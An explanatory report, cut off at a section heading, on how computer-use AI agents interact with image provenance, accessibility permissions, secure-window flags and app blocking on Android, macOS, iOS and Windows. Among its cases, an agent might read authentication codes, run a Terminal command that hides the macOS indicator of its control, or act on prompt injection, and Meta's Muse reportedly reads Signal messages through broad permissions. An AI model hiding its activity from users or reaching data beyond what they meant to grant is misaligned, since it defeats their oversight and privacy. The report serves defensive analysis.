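Image files can carry a record of where they came from, and the main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program writes a manifest, which lists how the image was made and edited. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data, and signs the manifest cryptographically. Another program can then recalculate the hash and check the signature to see whether anyone has altered the image since, but C2PA doesn't stop anyone from deleting the manifest.

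Taking a screenshot of an image removes its manifest, even when no one intends to deceive. The capture tool copies only the displayed pixels into a new file, and the manifest is not part of them. An agent that puts a screenshot of a news photograph in a report has therefore removed the evidence of the photograph's origin. Some websites show a small badge on images that have a manifest, and a screenshot includes the badge. But a forger can draw the same badge on a fake, so an agent that needs to verify an image has to download the original file.

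A watermark in an image's pixels is more likely than markup to survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes to AI-generated images that people can't see but a detector can. An exact, full-size screenshot copies these changes, but shrinking or compressing it before sending it to a model can weaken them.

Watermarks can be designed to survive much more distortion than a screenshot introduces. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2020) trained one neural network to hide a code in an image and another to recover it. During training they distorted the images with blur, noise, colour shifts and changes of perspective. The trained system could reliably recover a 56-bit code from photographs of printed and displayed images.

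Deliberate attacks can remove invisible watermarks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked images and reconstructed them with a generative model. The results looked similar to the originals, but detectors often could no longer find the watermark. An agent that only takes screenshots doesn't alter images this way, so a robust watermark should normally survive in its screenshots.

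The model can't be expected to notice an invisible watermark in a screenshot, so the agent's developer has to run the detector separately. C2PA allows a watermark to hold an identifier that points to a copy of the manifest in an online database. If the watermark is still readable and the database still has the manifest, software can recover the image's history from a screenshot.

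## Accessibility trees and app permissions

A label on a document works only if the app that opens the document honours it. Permissions on phones and computers are harder to ignore, because the operating system blocks an app's access to data until the user allows it. Most permissions cover one kind of data, such as contacts or photos. Permissions to read the accessibility tree or see the screen are much broader, and a computer-use agent usually needs at least one of them.

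### Who may read the accessibility tree

A screen reader has to read the text in every app, and people who can't use a mouse or touchscreen need software that presses buttons for them. Accessibility interfaces therefore let one program read and operate others, which operating systems otherwise try to prevent. The same access is useful to window managers, agents and malware.

Operating systems differ in how they control a program's access to other programs' accessibility trees. On a Mac, the user has to turn on access for each program in the privacy settings. Android requires the user to enable an accessibility service in the phone's settings and warns that the service can view and control the screen. An ordinary iPhone app can't read another app's tree. On Windows, an ordinary program can usually read another program's tree without the user granting permission.

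On Android, an accessibility service has access to all apps by default once the user enables it. If someone enables one so that an agent can reorder groceries, the agent can also read their bank app until they turn the service off.

Employers can make the decision for their staff. An Apple engineer explained in the developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta* that from macOS 27.0 onwards, the configuration profiles companies install on Macs can't grant Accessibility access. Administrators have to use a newer system called declarative device management instead. In one beta version, an old profile installed without an error and granted access to the whole disk, but macOS ignored its Accessibility setting.

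### How Android withholds sensitive views

Android's `accessibilityDataSensitive` attribute, which Klarna uses for its customers' account numbers, limits what a service can read after the user has enabled it. It works in three steps:

1. The app's developer marks a view, Android's term for an element of the interface, as sensitive.
2. The developer of an accessibility service states in its configuration whether it is an accessibility tool. Google Play reserves this description for apps whose main purpose is to help disabled people, such as screen readers and voice control.
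3. When the service requests the contents of a window, Android checks the statement and supplies the marked view only to a declared tool.

The attribute is available from Android 14. By default, Android also treats a view as sensitive if the developer has set it to reject taps while another window covers it. That setting is a common defence against apps that trick users into pressing hidden buttons, so a payment button that uses it also gets the newer protection automatically.

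The attribute doesn't affect screenshots because Android applies it when a service requests the tree, while the compositor works with the finished image. The developer has to block screenshots of the window separately.

The attribute also relies on honest declarations, and Google Play's review of them doesn't cover apps that users install from elsewhere.

### What closing the tree costs disabled users

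Some developers hide information from every accessibility service, including screen readers. Varo's Android app does this with the account balance. Hiding it stops malware that relies on the accessibility tree from reading the balance, but a blind customer using a screen reader hears only "user balance".

Developers who want to keep agents out of their apps would gain little by removing labels or hiding whole screens from the accessibility tree, since agents can use the screen image instead. Screen reader users usually can't, so these changes would make the apps harder for them to use.

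Android's attribute is much better for disabled users because it doesn't block screen readers, but it can still exclude some people. For example, a person with limited hand movement might use a general-purpose agent to fill in bank forms. Google defines accessibility tools by what the app is for, not who uses it, so the agent would lose access to the marked fields. If Google let developers declare all such agents as accessibility tools, the attribute would no longer protect anyone's data from them.

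### Permissions by type of data

An app requests the user's address book through an interface that the operating system controls. If the user has refused the Contacts permission, the app gets nothing. Photos work similarly, and the user can often share a few pictures instead of the whole library. Android has a separate permission for text messages. On a Mac, messages and emails are in protected folders that most apps can't open.

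These permissions protect the stored data but not the data shown on the screen. An agent that can see the screen and click can read the data by opening the app that is allowed to display it.

| Data | Permission an app normally needs | How an agent could get it through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Contacts | Start an email and read the suggested addresses |
| Photos | Photos, sometimes limited to selected pictures | Open the photo library and scroll |
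| Messages | SMS on Android, access to protected folders on a Mac | Open a conversation or read a notification |
| Location | Location | Open a map centred on the user's position |

An agent that can see the screen but not click gets only what the user displays. If it can also click, it can reach almost anything the user can. Withholding narrower permissions, such as Contacts, still makes bulk collection harder. An app with that permission can copy 2,000 entries almost instantly, while an agent without it has to scroll through them in view of the user.

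Apple's description of Mac permissions shows how much an app can do when it is allowed to control the screen. In macOS 27.2, a single setting named Device Control and Data Access let an app read and send email, change contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a report by 9to5Mac's Chance Miller on what Apple tells users about this setting.

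### Gemini and authentication codes

On 19 November 2026, Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents the feature as a way to automate repetitive work in apps and websites. It can click, type, navigate menus and fill in forms, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users' Behalf* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

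According to Cross (2026) in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, Google's documentation warns that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, the short codes that a website requests in addition to a password and often sends to the user's phone. This is a secondhand account, but the risk follows from how such agents work. A code in a messaging app is ordinary text on the screen, and no operating system has a separate permission for it.

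Suppose a user asks Gemini to download an invoice, and the supplier's website texts a login code. If the text also appears on the user's Mac, Gemini could read the code and finish logging in, which may be what the user wants. But the code is supposed to stop someone who has only the password. If an agent can use the saved password and read the code, an attacker who gains control of the agent can log in without the phone.

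Cross also reports Google's warning that prompt injection could trigger unintended actions in any app Gemini can access. Google considers code editors and developer tools riskier than other apps because an agent can use them to run commands or change files.

Users can choose which apps Gemini may access, watch a live preview, and stop Gemini at any time. Gemini also asks for confirmation before sensitive steps. But if a user selects "Always allow" for an app, the permission also applies to later tasks. Someone who selects it for a messaging app so that Gemini can look up an address could also be giving Gemini access to every code that arrives there afterwards.

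### What Apple changed in macOS 27.3

Three days before Google's launch, Apple released the second beta of macOS 27.3 with new permissions for apps that control the Mac or read its files. Apple had previously warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access, which lets an app read almost all of a user's files, in ways that could expose emails, messages and browsing history. Apple said that more capable and autonomous agents would increase the risk, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*.

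Apple split Device Control and Data Access into two settings, Accessibility and System & App Protection Override. It also changed Full Disk Access.

| Setting | Intended for | What the user can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Screen readers, voice control and other assistive technology | Allow or refuse access |
| System & App Protection Override | Automation tools and other apps that control apps | Particular apps, or the entire Mac |
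| Full Disk Access | Backup and security software | Particular protected folders, or all data |

An agent would normally need the second setting. Its user can, for example, let it control Mail but not Messages. The user can also require an app to ask each time it needs access, instead of granting permission indefinitely. While one app controls another through the override, macOS displays a blue indicator in the menu bar.

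Apple makes full access harder to grant than limited access. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is "Choose Folders". To bypass the system's protections instead, the user has to click a separate red "OK" button for each type of data, turn on the access and then enter a password. Afterwards, a red warning symbol stays beside the app in the Files & Folders settings.

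The override has a similar dialog. Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026) quotes Apple's list of what the user must confirm, including reading, changing and deleting all data, viewing hidden photos, using websites as the user, and monitoring everything the user does. The list is much clearer than a single switch because the user learns that control of the screen also means access to data.

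The new prompts apply only to new requests, so an agent that users gave full control before the update keeps it. Developers of assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, a special right that Apple gives to an app, so that new installations work as they did before. Pogorelec reports that known apps can keep their existing behaviour without an entitlement for now.

Granting access by app suits agents better than granting it by data type, since agents work through apps, but one app can contain several kinds of sensitive data. An agent that can control Mail but not Messages may be unable to open codes sent by text, but it can read codes and password reset links sent by email. If it can control a browser, it may be able to open the web version of an app the user has excluded. Even the full override doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, but Tsai notes that an app can get some of that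 data indirectly by controlling other apps.

A restriction on which apps an agent may control also has to apply to its screenshots. Otherwise, if the agent has separate permission to record the whole screen, a notification from Messages can appear in a screenshot while the agent is working in Mail.

### Developers' objections

Apple commentator John Gruber approved of the changes and thought they gave users more control. Several developers disagreed. Tsai, who develops Mac apps, found the settings confusing. He couldn't match Apple's announcement to what he saw on screen, and Apple uses the word "control" for different kinds of access in different settings. He had expected Apple to separate reading from controlling, but Apple still describes the Accessibility setting as letting apps "control apps as if they were you."

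This wording matters for agents because the Accessibility setting doesn't let users choose which apps an agent can access. If a developer could present an agent as assistive technology and get the simpler prompt, the user could no longer restrict the agent to Mail. Apple therefore has to decide which apps count as assistive, as Google does on Android.

Tsai also objected that an app couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had allowed. Its developer had to explain the steps for granting access and hope that the user followed them. Tsai also wanted a read-only option, so that an app that only searches files couldn't damage them. A read-only option would make an agent that summarises documents safer too, although the agent could still send their contents elsewhere.

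Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubted that apps would handle every combination of permissions or that users would understand what they were choosing. He would prefer that apps present the combination they need in terms users can follow. A long series of "OK" buttons may also teach people to click without reading, especially if an agent won't work until they finish.

Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, complained that Apple had added more alerts when people had asked for fewer so that agents could work without constant supervision. He has a Mac with no personal data and wants it to build iPhone apps unattended. Apple's warnings have little value there, but many people will run an agent on the same Mac as their email and photos, where the warnings describe a real risk.

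Pogorelec cites complaints from early testers on Reddit that the indicator appears even for apps the user already trusts, such as window managers, and has no dismiss button. Apple has a good reason to make it hard to hide, because a user may not otherwise notice that an agent is working in another app. But if a window manager keeps the indicator on all day, the user may stop paying attention to it.

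The permission system itself also has problems. Tsai says customers often report that an app they have added doesn't appear in the list. To repair the settings, some have to turn off System Integrity Protection, which prevents software from modifying macOS, and then grant every permission to every app again. Apple's more detailed choices will give users little control if macOS doesn't record them reliably.

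### Changes before the final release

In the third beta, Apple added Private Folders, which lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). This seems to answer at least part of the criticism, namely Tsai's complaint that apps couldn't say which folders they needed.

*macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the new prompts also tell the user how many emails or messages the app could access. A request for access to 40,000 emails may make a user think more carefully than a general privacy warning would.

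Apple issued a release candidate for macOS 27.3 on 7 December. It will become the public version if nobody finds further bugs, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). TecStudio's *Apple libera primeira versão candidata do macOS 27.3 com novos recursos* (2026) reports that the release candidate keeps the new controls for Full Disk Access and the menu bar indicator, and that Apple hasn't announced a date for the final release.

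The release candidate still has no setting to turn off the indicator. TecStudio mentions a Terminal command that hides it, which worked in the third beta after an earlier update had broken the original method. If the command still works, an agent that can use the Terminal might be able to run it and hide the sign that the agent is controlling the Mac.

### Signal's complaint about third-party agents

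The messaging app Signal objects to the assistants built into operating systems and also to agents that other companies add to a phone or computer, such as Meta's Muse. Whittaker writes that users are encouraged to grant these added agents deep permissions during setup. The agents often use accessibility settings meant to help people operate their devices, and Whittaker compares this access to a "skeleton key".

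The comparison is fair when a single permission gives access to every app. A user who grants Muse that permission so it can help with a calendar may also let it read Signal. The new option on the Mac to choose which apps are included would let a careful user leave Signal out, but it wouldn't let Signal block access itself.

Whittaker wants developers to be able to exclude their apps from AI access, and Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for a simple way to do this across the screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces. Signal already blocks screenshots on phones, but that doesn't stop an agent from finding messages in the device's files. On macOS, Signal says it can't currently block even screenshots.

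Whittaker is cautiously optimistic because Google and Apple are talking with Signal about the problem. The post also links to an October announcement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that users can now exclude apps from Siri AI. That setting applies to Apple's own assistant, so it doesn't address the complaint about Muse.

On Android, an app can already get part of what Signal wants by marking its messages with `accessibilityDataSensitive`. Screen readers could still read the marked messages, but Muse would not receive them in the accessibility tree unless it were a declared accessibility tool. Any broader opt-out would need a similar exception for screen readers, or blind people could lose access to private messages because other people use agents.

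## Blocking screen capture with secure windows and DRM

An app can mark a window as secure, which tells the operating system to leave it out of screenshots and recordings. A program that captures the screen gets a blank area instead, so this works well against a pixel-only agent. The window's text stays in the accessibility tree, whereas Android's `accessibilityDataSensitive` attribute keeps text out of the tree but leaves it on the screen.

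### How Android blanks a window

Android developers make a window secure with a flag called `FLAG_SECURE`, which takes a few lines of code. It works in three steps:

1. Android marks the window's surface, the image that the app draws into, as secure.
2. The compositor checks where the combined image is going. The phone's own display counts as secure, but a screenshot, a recording or an unprotected external display does not.
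3. If the destination isn't secure, the compositor leaves out the marked surface.

*Android Secure Surfaces*, by the developer xckevin, explains that the compositor skips secure surfaces when the system takes a screenshot or an app records the screen. OmniROM's *Add isProtected flag to Output*, a change to the compositor's code, shows that each output is non-secure unless the system marks it secure. The protected app doesn't need to detect the capture, and an ordinary recording app can't override the flag.

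The Android Open Source Project's *5.8. Secure Media* requires phones that support secure external displays to protect the picture in transit. Their wired video ports must support HDCP, which encrypts video on its way to a screen, and wireless links need HDCP or similarly strong encryption.

These rules affect agents such as HIDAgent, which run on a second computer and receive the phone's screen image through a video adapter. If the phone treats the adapter as a non-secure display, the agent sees a blank area where the banking app should be.

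The flag has existed since the first version of Android, and Google didn't design it with agents in mind. Android Developers recommends it for banking apps and password managers. It is meant to protect against malicious apps that collect screenshots in the background, and against fraud in which a caller persuades someone to share their screen through a legitimate app. The flag also keeps account details out of the thumbnails that Android shows when a user switches between apps.

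Google requires every app on Google Play to respect the flag and not to help users bypass it in other apps. The rule penalizes developers who try to capture protected screens another way, but it covers only apps distributed through the store.

The flag sometimes fails to detect that a recording is under way, according to Android Developers, and xckevin once saw a recorder capture part of an interface that had the flag set. Part of a window, such as a video player, can also have its own surface. Android has a separate secure setting for these surfaces, according to a comment in the e Foundation's copy of the source code. A bank that relies on the flag therefore needs to test each screen.

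### What the flag leaves open

According to Android Developers, `FLAG_SECURE` keeps a window's content out of screenshots and off non-secure displays. The flag's definition doesn't mention the accessibility tree, and a screen reader can still read a secure window aloud. An agent that runs as an accessibility service can also read the window's text, unless the app has marked that text as sensitive.

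| Flags the app sets | Pixel-only agent | Agent using an ordinary accessibility service | Screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Reads the balance | Reads the balance | Reads the balance |
| `accessibilityDataSensitive` only | Reads the balance | Gets an empty value | Reads the balance |
| `FLAG_SECURE` only | Gets a blank area | Reads the balance | Reads the balance |
| Both | Gets a blank area | Gets an empty value | Reads the balance |

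A hybrid agent can get the balance in every row except the last, because it can use whichever source isn't blocked. Setting both flags hides the balance from all three kinds of agent without affecting blind customers, as long as their screen reader is a declared accessibility tool.

`FLAG_SECURE` blocks screenshots but not taps. An agent that sees a blank area might tap where it expects a back button, and could confirm a payment it can't see. The program around the model could prevent this by stopping the task when a screenshot comes back blank.

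### Windows and the iPhone

Windows has a similar flag, `WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE`, according to Piracy Monitor's *Signal blocks Microsoft’s Windows Recall auto-screenshot feature to improve privacy, unlicensed captures*. When an app sets this flag on its own window, Windows leaves that window out of captures. Microsoft also blocks captures in its own products, as the earlier example of Outlook in Edge showed.

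Apple has offered iPhone developers less control over screen capture. Before iOS 27, a developer asked on Apple's forum how to protect private chats and customer data from screenshots. In the thread, *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, an Apple engineer replied that there was no public API for preventing screenshots. An iPhone app can register for screenshot notifications, but they arrive after the system has saved the image. Screen recording notifications also arrive too late to keep out anything visible when the recording starts.

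Some banking and messaging apps on the iPhone protect their screens anyway. The developer pointed out that several code libraries do this by placing content inside a password field, which iOS leaves out of screen captures. The engineer said this was a side effect that could stop working at any time. A bank relying on it could lose its protection in a routine iOS update.

### The protected video path

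Film studios and streaming services use digital rights management (DRM) to control how people watch and copy their videos. On Android, an app obtains the key to decrypt a video under a licence, and Android Open Source Project explains that the licence's terms limit what the app can do with it. The strictest systems also protect the video after decryption:

1. A protected area of the device's hardware, called the trusted execution environment, decrypts the video.
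2. A secure decoder turns the result into frames and stores them in protected buffers, which ordinary software can't read.
3. The frames reach the display only if there is a hardware-protected path to it. Otherwise, according to Hubwiz's *Android.Views.DisplayFlags.SupportsProtectedBuffers Field*, the viewer may see a blank region.

A protected video path is stronger than a secure window. The compositor has the secure window's image and leaves it out of captures only because a rule requires it. Ordinary software never has the frames of a video on the protected path, so a screenshot can't copy them.

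Many devices use a weaker form of DRM. Widevine, Google's DRM system, has three levels, and only the highest, L1, keeps the keys, the decryption and the decoded video in protected hardware. Certified Android phones and smart TVs commonly have L1. Fora Soft reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox on desktop computers use Widevine L3, which runs entirely in software, so streaming services often limit them to a lower resolution. On these computers, the browser and operating system determine whether an agent's screenshot shows the video.

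In either case, the protection covers the video but not the buttons around it. An agent can start a protected training video for an employee, but it can't summarise the slides if the video appears as a blank rectangle in the screenshot.

### Signal and Windows Recall

Signal was one of the first messaging apps to use capture blocking against an AI feature, Microsoft's Recall. Recall, which Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a database that the user can search. Microsoft withdrew it after heavy criticism and later brought it back with more security. Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that it remains risky on shared or malware-infected computers, because the database can contain passwords, card numbers and health information.

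On 21 May 2025, Signal announced a setting called Screen security, which it turned on by default on Windows 11. The setting sets a Windows flag on Signal's window so that neither Recall nor any other screenshot program can capture the chats. jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, calls this a DRM flag and compares the result to a screenshot of a film. However, Windows leaves Signal's window out of the capture rather than sending its messages along a protected video path.

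Microsoft excluded private browsing windows from Recall by default but gave other developers no setting to exclude their own windows. Signal would have preferred to block only Recall's screenshots, but it had to block all of them.

Users can turn off Screen security after a warning. Signal's help page *Screen Security* advises them to turn off Recall or exclude Signal with Recall's own filter before doing so. They can then take screenshots without letting Recall collect their chats.

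### Blocking assistants on phones

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced similar measures against Siri AI and Gemini, the assistants that Apple and Google have built into their phones. Both can read the screen to answer questions about it. Signal's encryption doesn't prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt a message to display it.

On iOS 27, Signal's Block Siri AI setting blocks screenshots by default, both inside the app and in app-switcher previews. Levytam (2026), in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default*, reports that version 8.37 also blocks screen recordings and lets users pause the protection for ten minutes.

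On Android, Signal waits to turn on Screen security until it detects an assistant asking to read the screen. The setting then blocks all screenshots of the app until the user turns it off. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), Signal doesn't block screenshots from the start because, on many phones other than Google's Pixel, it can't reliably detect when a user tries to take a blocked screenshot. The attempt would fail without explanation, and the user might think the phone was broken.

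This approach causes less inconvenience, but it depends on Signal recognising the assistant. A prompt lets the user turn the setting back off, and after that the prompt doesn't appear again for 90 days. Users who want protection from the start can turn on Screen security themselves.

Some news reports described the change more broadly. Smalley (2026) wrote in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* that Signal would, by default, stop users of both systems from taking screenshots. That is accurate for iOS 27 but not for Android phones on which Signal hasn't detected an assistant.

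In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the update as "a useful new barrier". The default matters a great deal because one careless member's phone can expose the whole conversation.

### Where Signal's block falls short

Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, calls the remedy "incomplete" in the announcement. It protects only one person's device, and agents that can read the device's files can still reach stored messages. If a member of a group chat has turned the setting off, or uses a phone on which Signal can't detect the assistant, that person's assistant may still read everyone's messages.

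Signal still can't protect its Mac app because it has found no macOS API that reliably blocks screenshots. macOS can protect a window from continuous recording, but most agents take individual screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to add the app to the list of apps that Siri may not read.

Apple introduced the same list on the iPhone in iOS 27.2. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that this met one of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's requests. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) reports that Siri also can't answer questions about the screen in an excluded app. The setting is more precise than Signal's block because it excludes Siri without affecting the user's own screenshots, but each user has to set it. Android has no equivalent for Gemini. Users can turn off its automatic screen reading only for all apps at once.

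Tests of Meta's agent, Muse, suggest that private messages can get past a block on screenshots. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, relays a Meta employee's account that Muse reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. Such accounts are weak evidence by themselves, because Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts and couldn't establish whether Muse had shown people real data or invented it. A member of Meta's AI team thought the agent was hallucinating messages.

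Reuters then tried to reproduce the access to Signal with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, summarises the results:

- On an Android phone, Muse read messages through its permission to read notifications.
- On a Mac, it used Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools.
- On an iPhone, the same requests failed.

Reuters published these results two days before Signal's announcement, so they don't show how well the new block works. But on Android, the block wouldn't have stopped Muse from getting message text the way it did, through notifications. A notification with a message preview appears outside Signal's window, and an app with the right permission receives its text directly. Hiding the preview would prevent this.

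A Meta employee found that Muse could read Android notifications by default, while Meta says that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Both could be true if users grant a long list of permissions during setup without noticing this one. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) adds that Apple has since restricted the accessibility route on Macs with its new permissions for agents.

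### What users lose

Operating systems generally apply these flags to every capture, so a person who wants to save threatening messages as evidence is blocked just as Siri AI is. On an iPhone they can use Levytam's ten-minute pause, but any assistant that reads the screen then can see the messages too.

Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union or mainland China. If Signal's default applies there too, users in those places lose the ability to take screenshots for no benefit, because the assistant it blocks isn't available to them.

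Disabled users can lose more than others when an app blocks screen capture. jlund warns that on Windows some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly while Screen security is on. A magnifier may need a copy of the picture to enlarge it. A screen reader mostly uses the accessibility tree, but the tree contains no useful description of a photo that a friend has just sent. If a blind user asks an AI assistant to describe the photo, the assistant needs to capture the screen, which the setting prevents.

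Signal has to choose a default that suits most of its users, and let the others change it, until operating systems offer the opt-out it has asked for. That default is reasonable for an app whose main purpose is privacy, but would be harder to justify in a recipe app.

### The Doubao dispute

The protection a secure window gives also depends on the software that captures the screen. This became a public issue in China in December 2025, after ByteDance launched a Doubao-branded assistant that was built into a phone and operated other apps for the user. Some popular apps soon refused to work with it.

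People posted videos alleging that the assistant could read secure windows, citing two Android permissions. They said it could use `READ_FRAME_BUFFER` to take image data from the graphics system without the normal screenshot interface, and `CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT` to see protected content such as the on-screen keyboards that banks use for passwords.

The Doubao team replied on 13 December that this misunderstood the technology, according to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), a newsflash whose title mistranslates "Doubao" as "Tofu Pocket". The team said the assistant uses the system's native screenshot interface, respects the secure flag and can't capture bank keyboards. It also said the assistant takes screenshots only after the user gives it an instruction, and sends them to a cloud model that doesn't keep them after the task.

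Android's documentation explains why people took the allegation seriously. Android Open Source Project's *受限的屏幕读取* ("Restricted screen reading") lists both permissions, along with `CAPTURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT`, as ways to capture the screen without asking the user. Up to Android 9, the system could grant them to privileged apps, which phone makers install as part of the system. Since Android 10, it has granted them only to apps with signature permissions, which normally means apps signed with the same cryptographic key as the system.

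Every other app has to ask the user for permission to record the screen, through an interface called MediaProjection. Android shows a dialog each time, and the user can't turn it off. Agreeing doesn't unlock secure windows, so an agent from an app store still gets a blank area where the banking app should be.

An app from a store therefore can't normally get the alleged permissions, but a phone maker can give them to an assistant it builds into the system. The Doubao team's statement, as GMT8 Press reports it, describes how the assistant takes screenshots but not which permissions it held. The critics' observation and the company's account would both be correct if the assistant held a permission to capture secure content but never used it.

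An independent test could show whether the assistant's screenshots leave out a secure window, but the result might not hold for the next version. If the assistant already holds the permission, the company could start using it in an update without the user or the bank seeing a new dialog. Inspecting the permissions would therefore be more informative than testing screenshots alone.

### Why system privileges matter

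Android has long treated the makers of the system differently from other developers. Openwall (2016) explained that apps signed with the system's key could use the screen capture interface without asking for permission, though the interface captured only non-secure content. Some of Android's rules for secure output also rely on trust. A program with the right privileges can create a secure virtual display, which has no physical screen. According to a comment in the source code hosted by the e Foundation, the display's creator "promises to take reasonable measures" against interception and recording.

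The same dependence applies to Signal's block. Signal can mark its window as secure on Android, but Google writes the compositor and also makes Gemini. Apple likewise makes both iOS and Siri AI. If either company let its assistant bypass the block, Signal couldn't stop it and might not find out quickly. There is no evidence that either has done this, and both have strong reasons not to, since banks rely on the same protections.

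A secure window is therefore an enforced safeguard against an agent from an app store, since the operating system applies the flag to it. The flag stops an assistant built into the system only as long as the system's maker chooses to apply it to its own software.

### Banking screens without the flag

The flag protects only apps that set it. *Android AI UX is great until it leaks your data* (Lodge, 2025) gives an everyday example. Lodge, who works for the security testing company Pen Test Partners, opened the British bank Monzo's app on a Pixel phone to check the balance. Holding a thumb at the bottom of the screen for too long started Circle to Search, which lets users search for anything they can see. While trying to close it, Lodge tapped the wrong place and submitted the screen's contents, and Gemini then described Lodge's balance and most recent purchase.

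Monzo hadn't set `FLAG_SECURE` on that screen. Lodge notes that Circle to Search works on any screen without the flag, including those that show documents, contacts or photos. A user who wants to prevent such accidents has to turn the feature off altogether.

This was one incident with one app in June 2025, so it doesn't show how many banks leave screens unprotected. Monzo may also have changed its app since. The example is still useful because nobody attacked the phone and Circle to Search worked as Google intended.

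The incident also changed how Lodge judges the missing flag. Testers often report it as a weakness, but Lodge had usually considered it too minor to mention unless the app was sensitive, because exposure required someone to take a screenshot deliberately or show their phone on a television by accident. AI features that capture the screen make exposure much more likely, and an agent that takes a screenshot after every step makes it routine.

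Lodge thinks Monzo should use the flag on many more screens but doesn't think the decision is obvious. Lodge has used the app's thumbnail to copy card details into another app, and has been frustrated by banking apps that prevent this. Customers may also want to screenshot a payment to prove they paid. Because developers set the flag on each window, a bank can protect the screens that show balances and card numbers and still allow screenshots of the payment receipt.

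## Checks that a person is acting

Secure windows limit what an agent can see, but they don't stop it from tapping. Many systems treat a tap or click as evidence that a person has decided to do something, such as agree to terms or send money. An agent can tap or click when nobody has made that decision.

### Trusted events and user gestures

A browser sends a web page an event for each click and key press. Every event has a property called `isTrusted`, which is true if the browser generated the event from input and false if a script in the page created it. Scripts can't change the value.

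Browsers don't perform the default action for most scripted events. If a script creates a key press, for example, no character appears in the text field. But a scripted click can still submit a form, so a site that wants to reject scripted clicks has to check `isTrusted` itself.

Browsers also normally stop a page from opening a pop-up window, filling the whole screen or showing a file picker unless the user has just clicked, tapped or pressed a key. Only trusted events count as gestures. After a gesture, the page has a few seconds to use the feature. Opening a pop-up uses up the gesture, so one click can't open several windows.

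Browser makers designed these rules to protect users from badly behaved pages, not to prove that a person is present. When an agent clicks through the operating system or an automation library such as Playwright, the browser marks the event as trusted, as it would a person's click. A pixel-only agent therefore passes the check, while an agent that reads the DOM and acts by running scripts in the page fails it.

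Consent dialogs don't establish that a person is acting either. An agent booking a hotel may click "Accept" on a cookie banner only because the banner covers the booking form, and the site then records consent that the user never gave. The browser draws requests for the user's camera or location outside the page, so an agent confined to the page can't click them, but one that controls the whole desktop can.

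### Input injected by the system

Phone apps can't tell injected input from a real touch by the route it takes. Software with enough privileges can add an event before the system chooses which window should receive it, so the event reaches the app just as a real touch would. Operating systems allow this partly to support assistive tools such as voice control.

On Android, an app with the `INJECT_EVENTS` permission can send taps and key presses to any window. Android normally grants this permission only to apps signed with the system's key, so an agent from an app store has to send them another way, such as through an accessibility service. `INJECT_EVENTS` doesn't itself let an app read the screen, though news reports often describe the two abilities together.

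Platforms can't reliably tell an agent from a person by input alone. Sacks (2026) reports in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* that banks couldn't make this distinction on the Doubao phone.

### How apps blocked the Doubao phone

The phone was the Nubia M153, which the Chinese manufacturer ZTE launched on 1 December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. It cost 3,499 yuan ($495) and was at first available only to developers and people in the industry. A user could ask the assistant to place an order, track a delivery or reply to a message. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that ZTE had given the assistant the `INJECT_EVENTS` permission.

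On 3 December, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out after the assistant tried to run it. The logout message mentioned an abnormal "login environment". In their apps, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked it too, as Sacks recounts.

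WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security checks. The Doubao team said the assistant used the permission only with the user's authorisation and would not make payments or verify the user's identity. The team was also responding to a separate allegation that the assistant could capture secure windows.

On 5 December, the team announced restrictions on collecting points and rewards, operating financial apps, and playing some games. TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) reports that the team was also negotiating with app developers. ByteDance suspended the assistant's use of financial apps altogether, according to Tech Edition (2025). Apps offer rewards to encourage people to return each day, so a phone that collects them automatically gives its owner an advantage and costs the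 app money.

Some media outlets reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives. A source familiar with the matter denied this, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025).

### A way for apps to refuse

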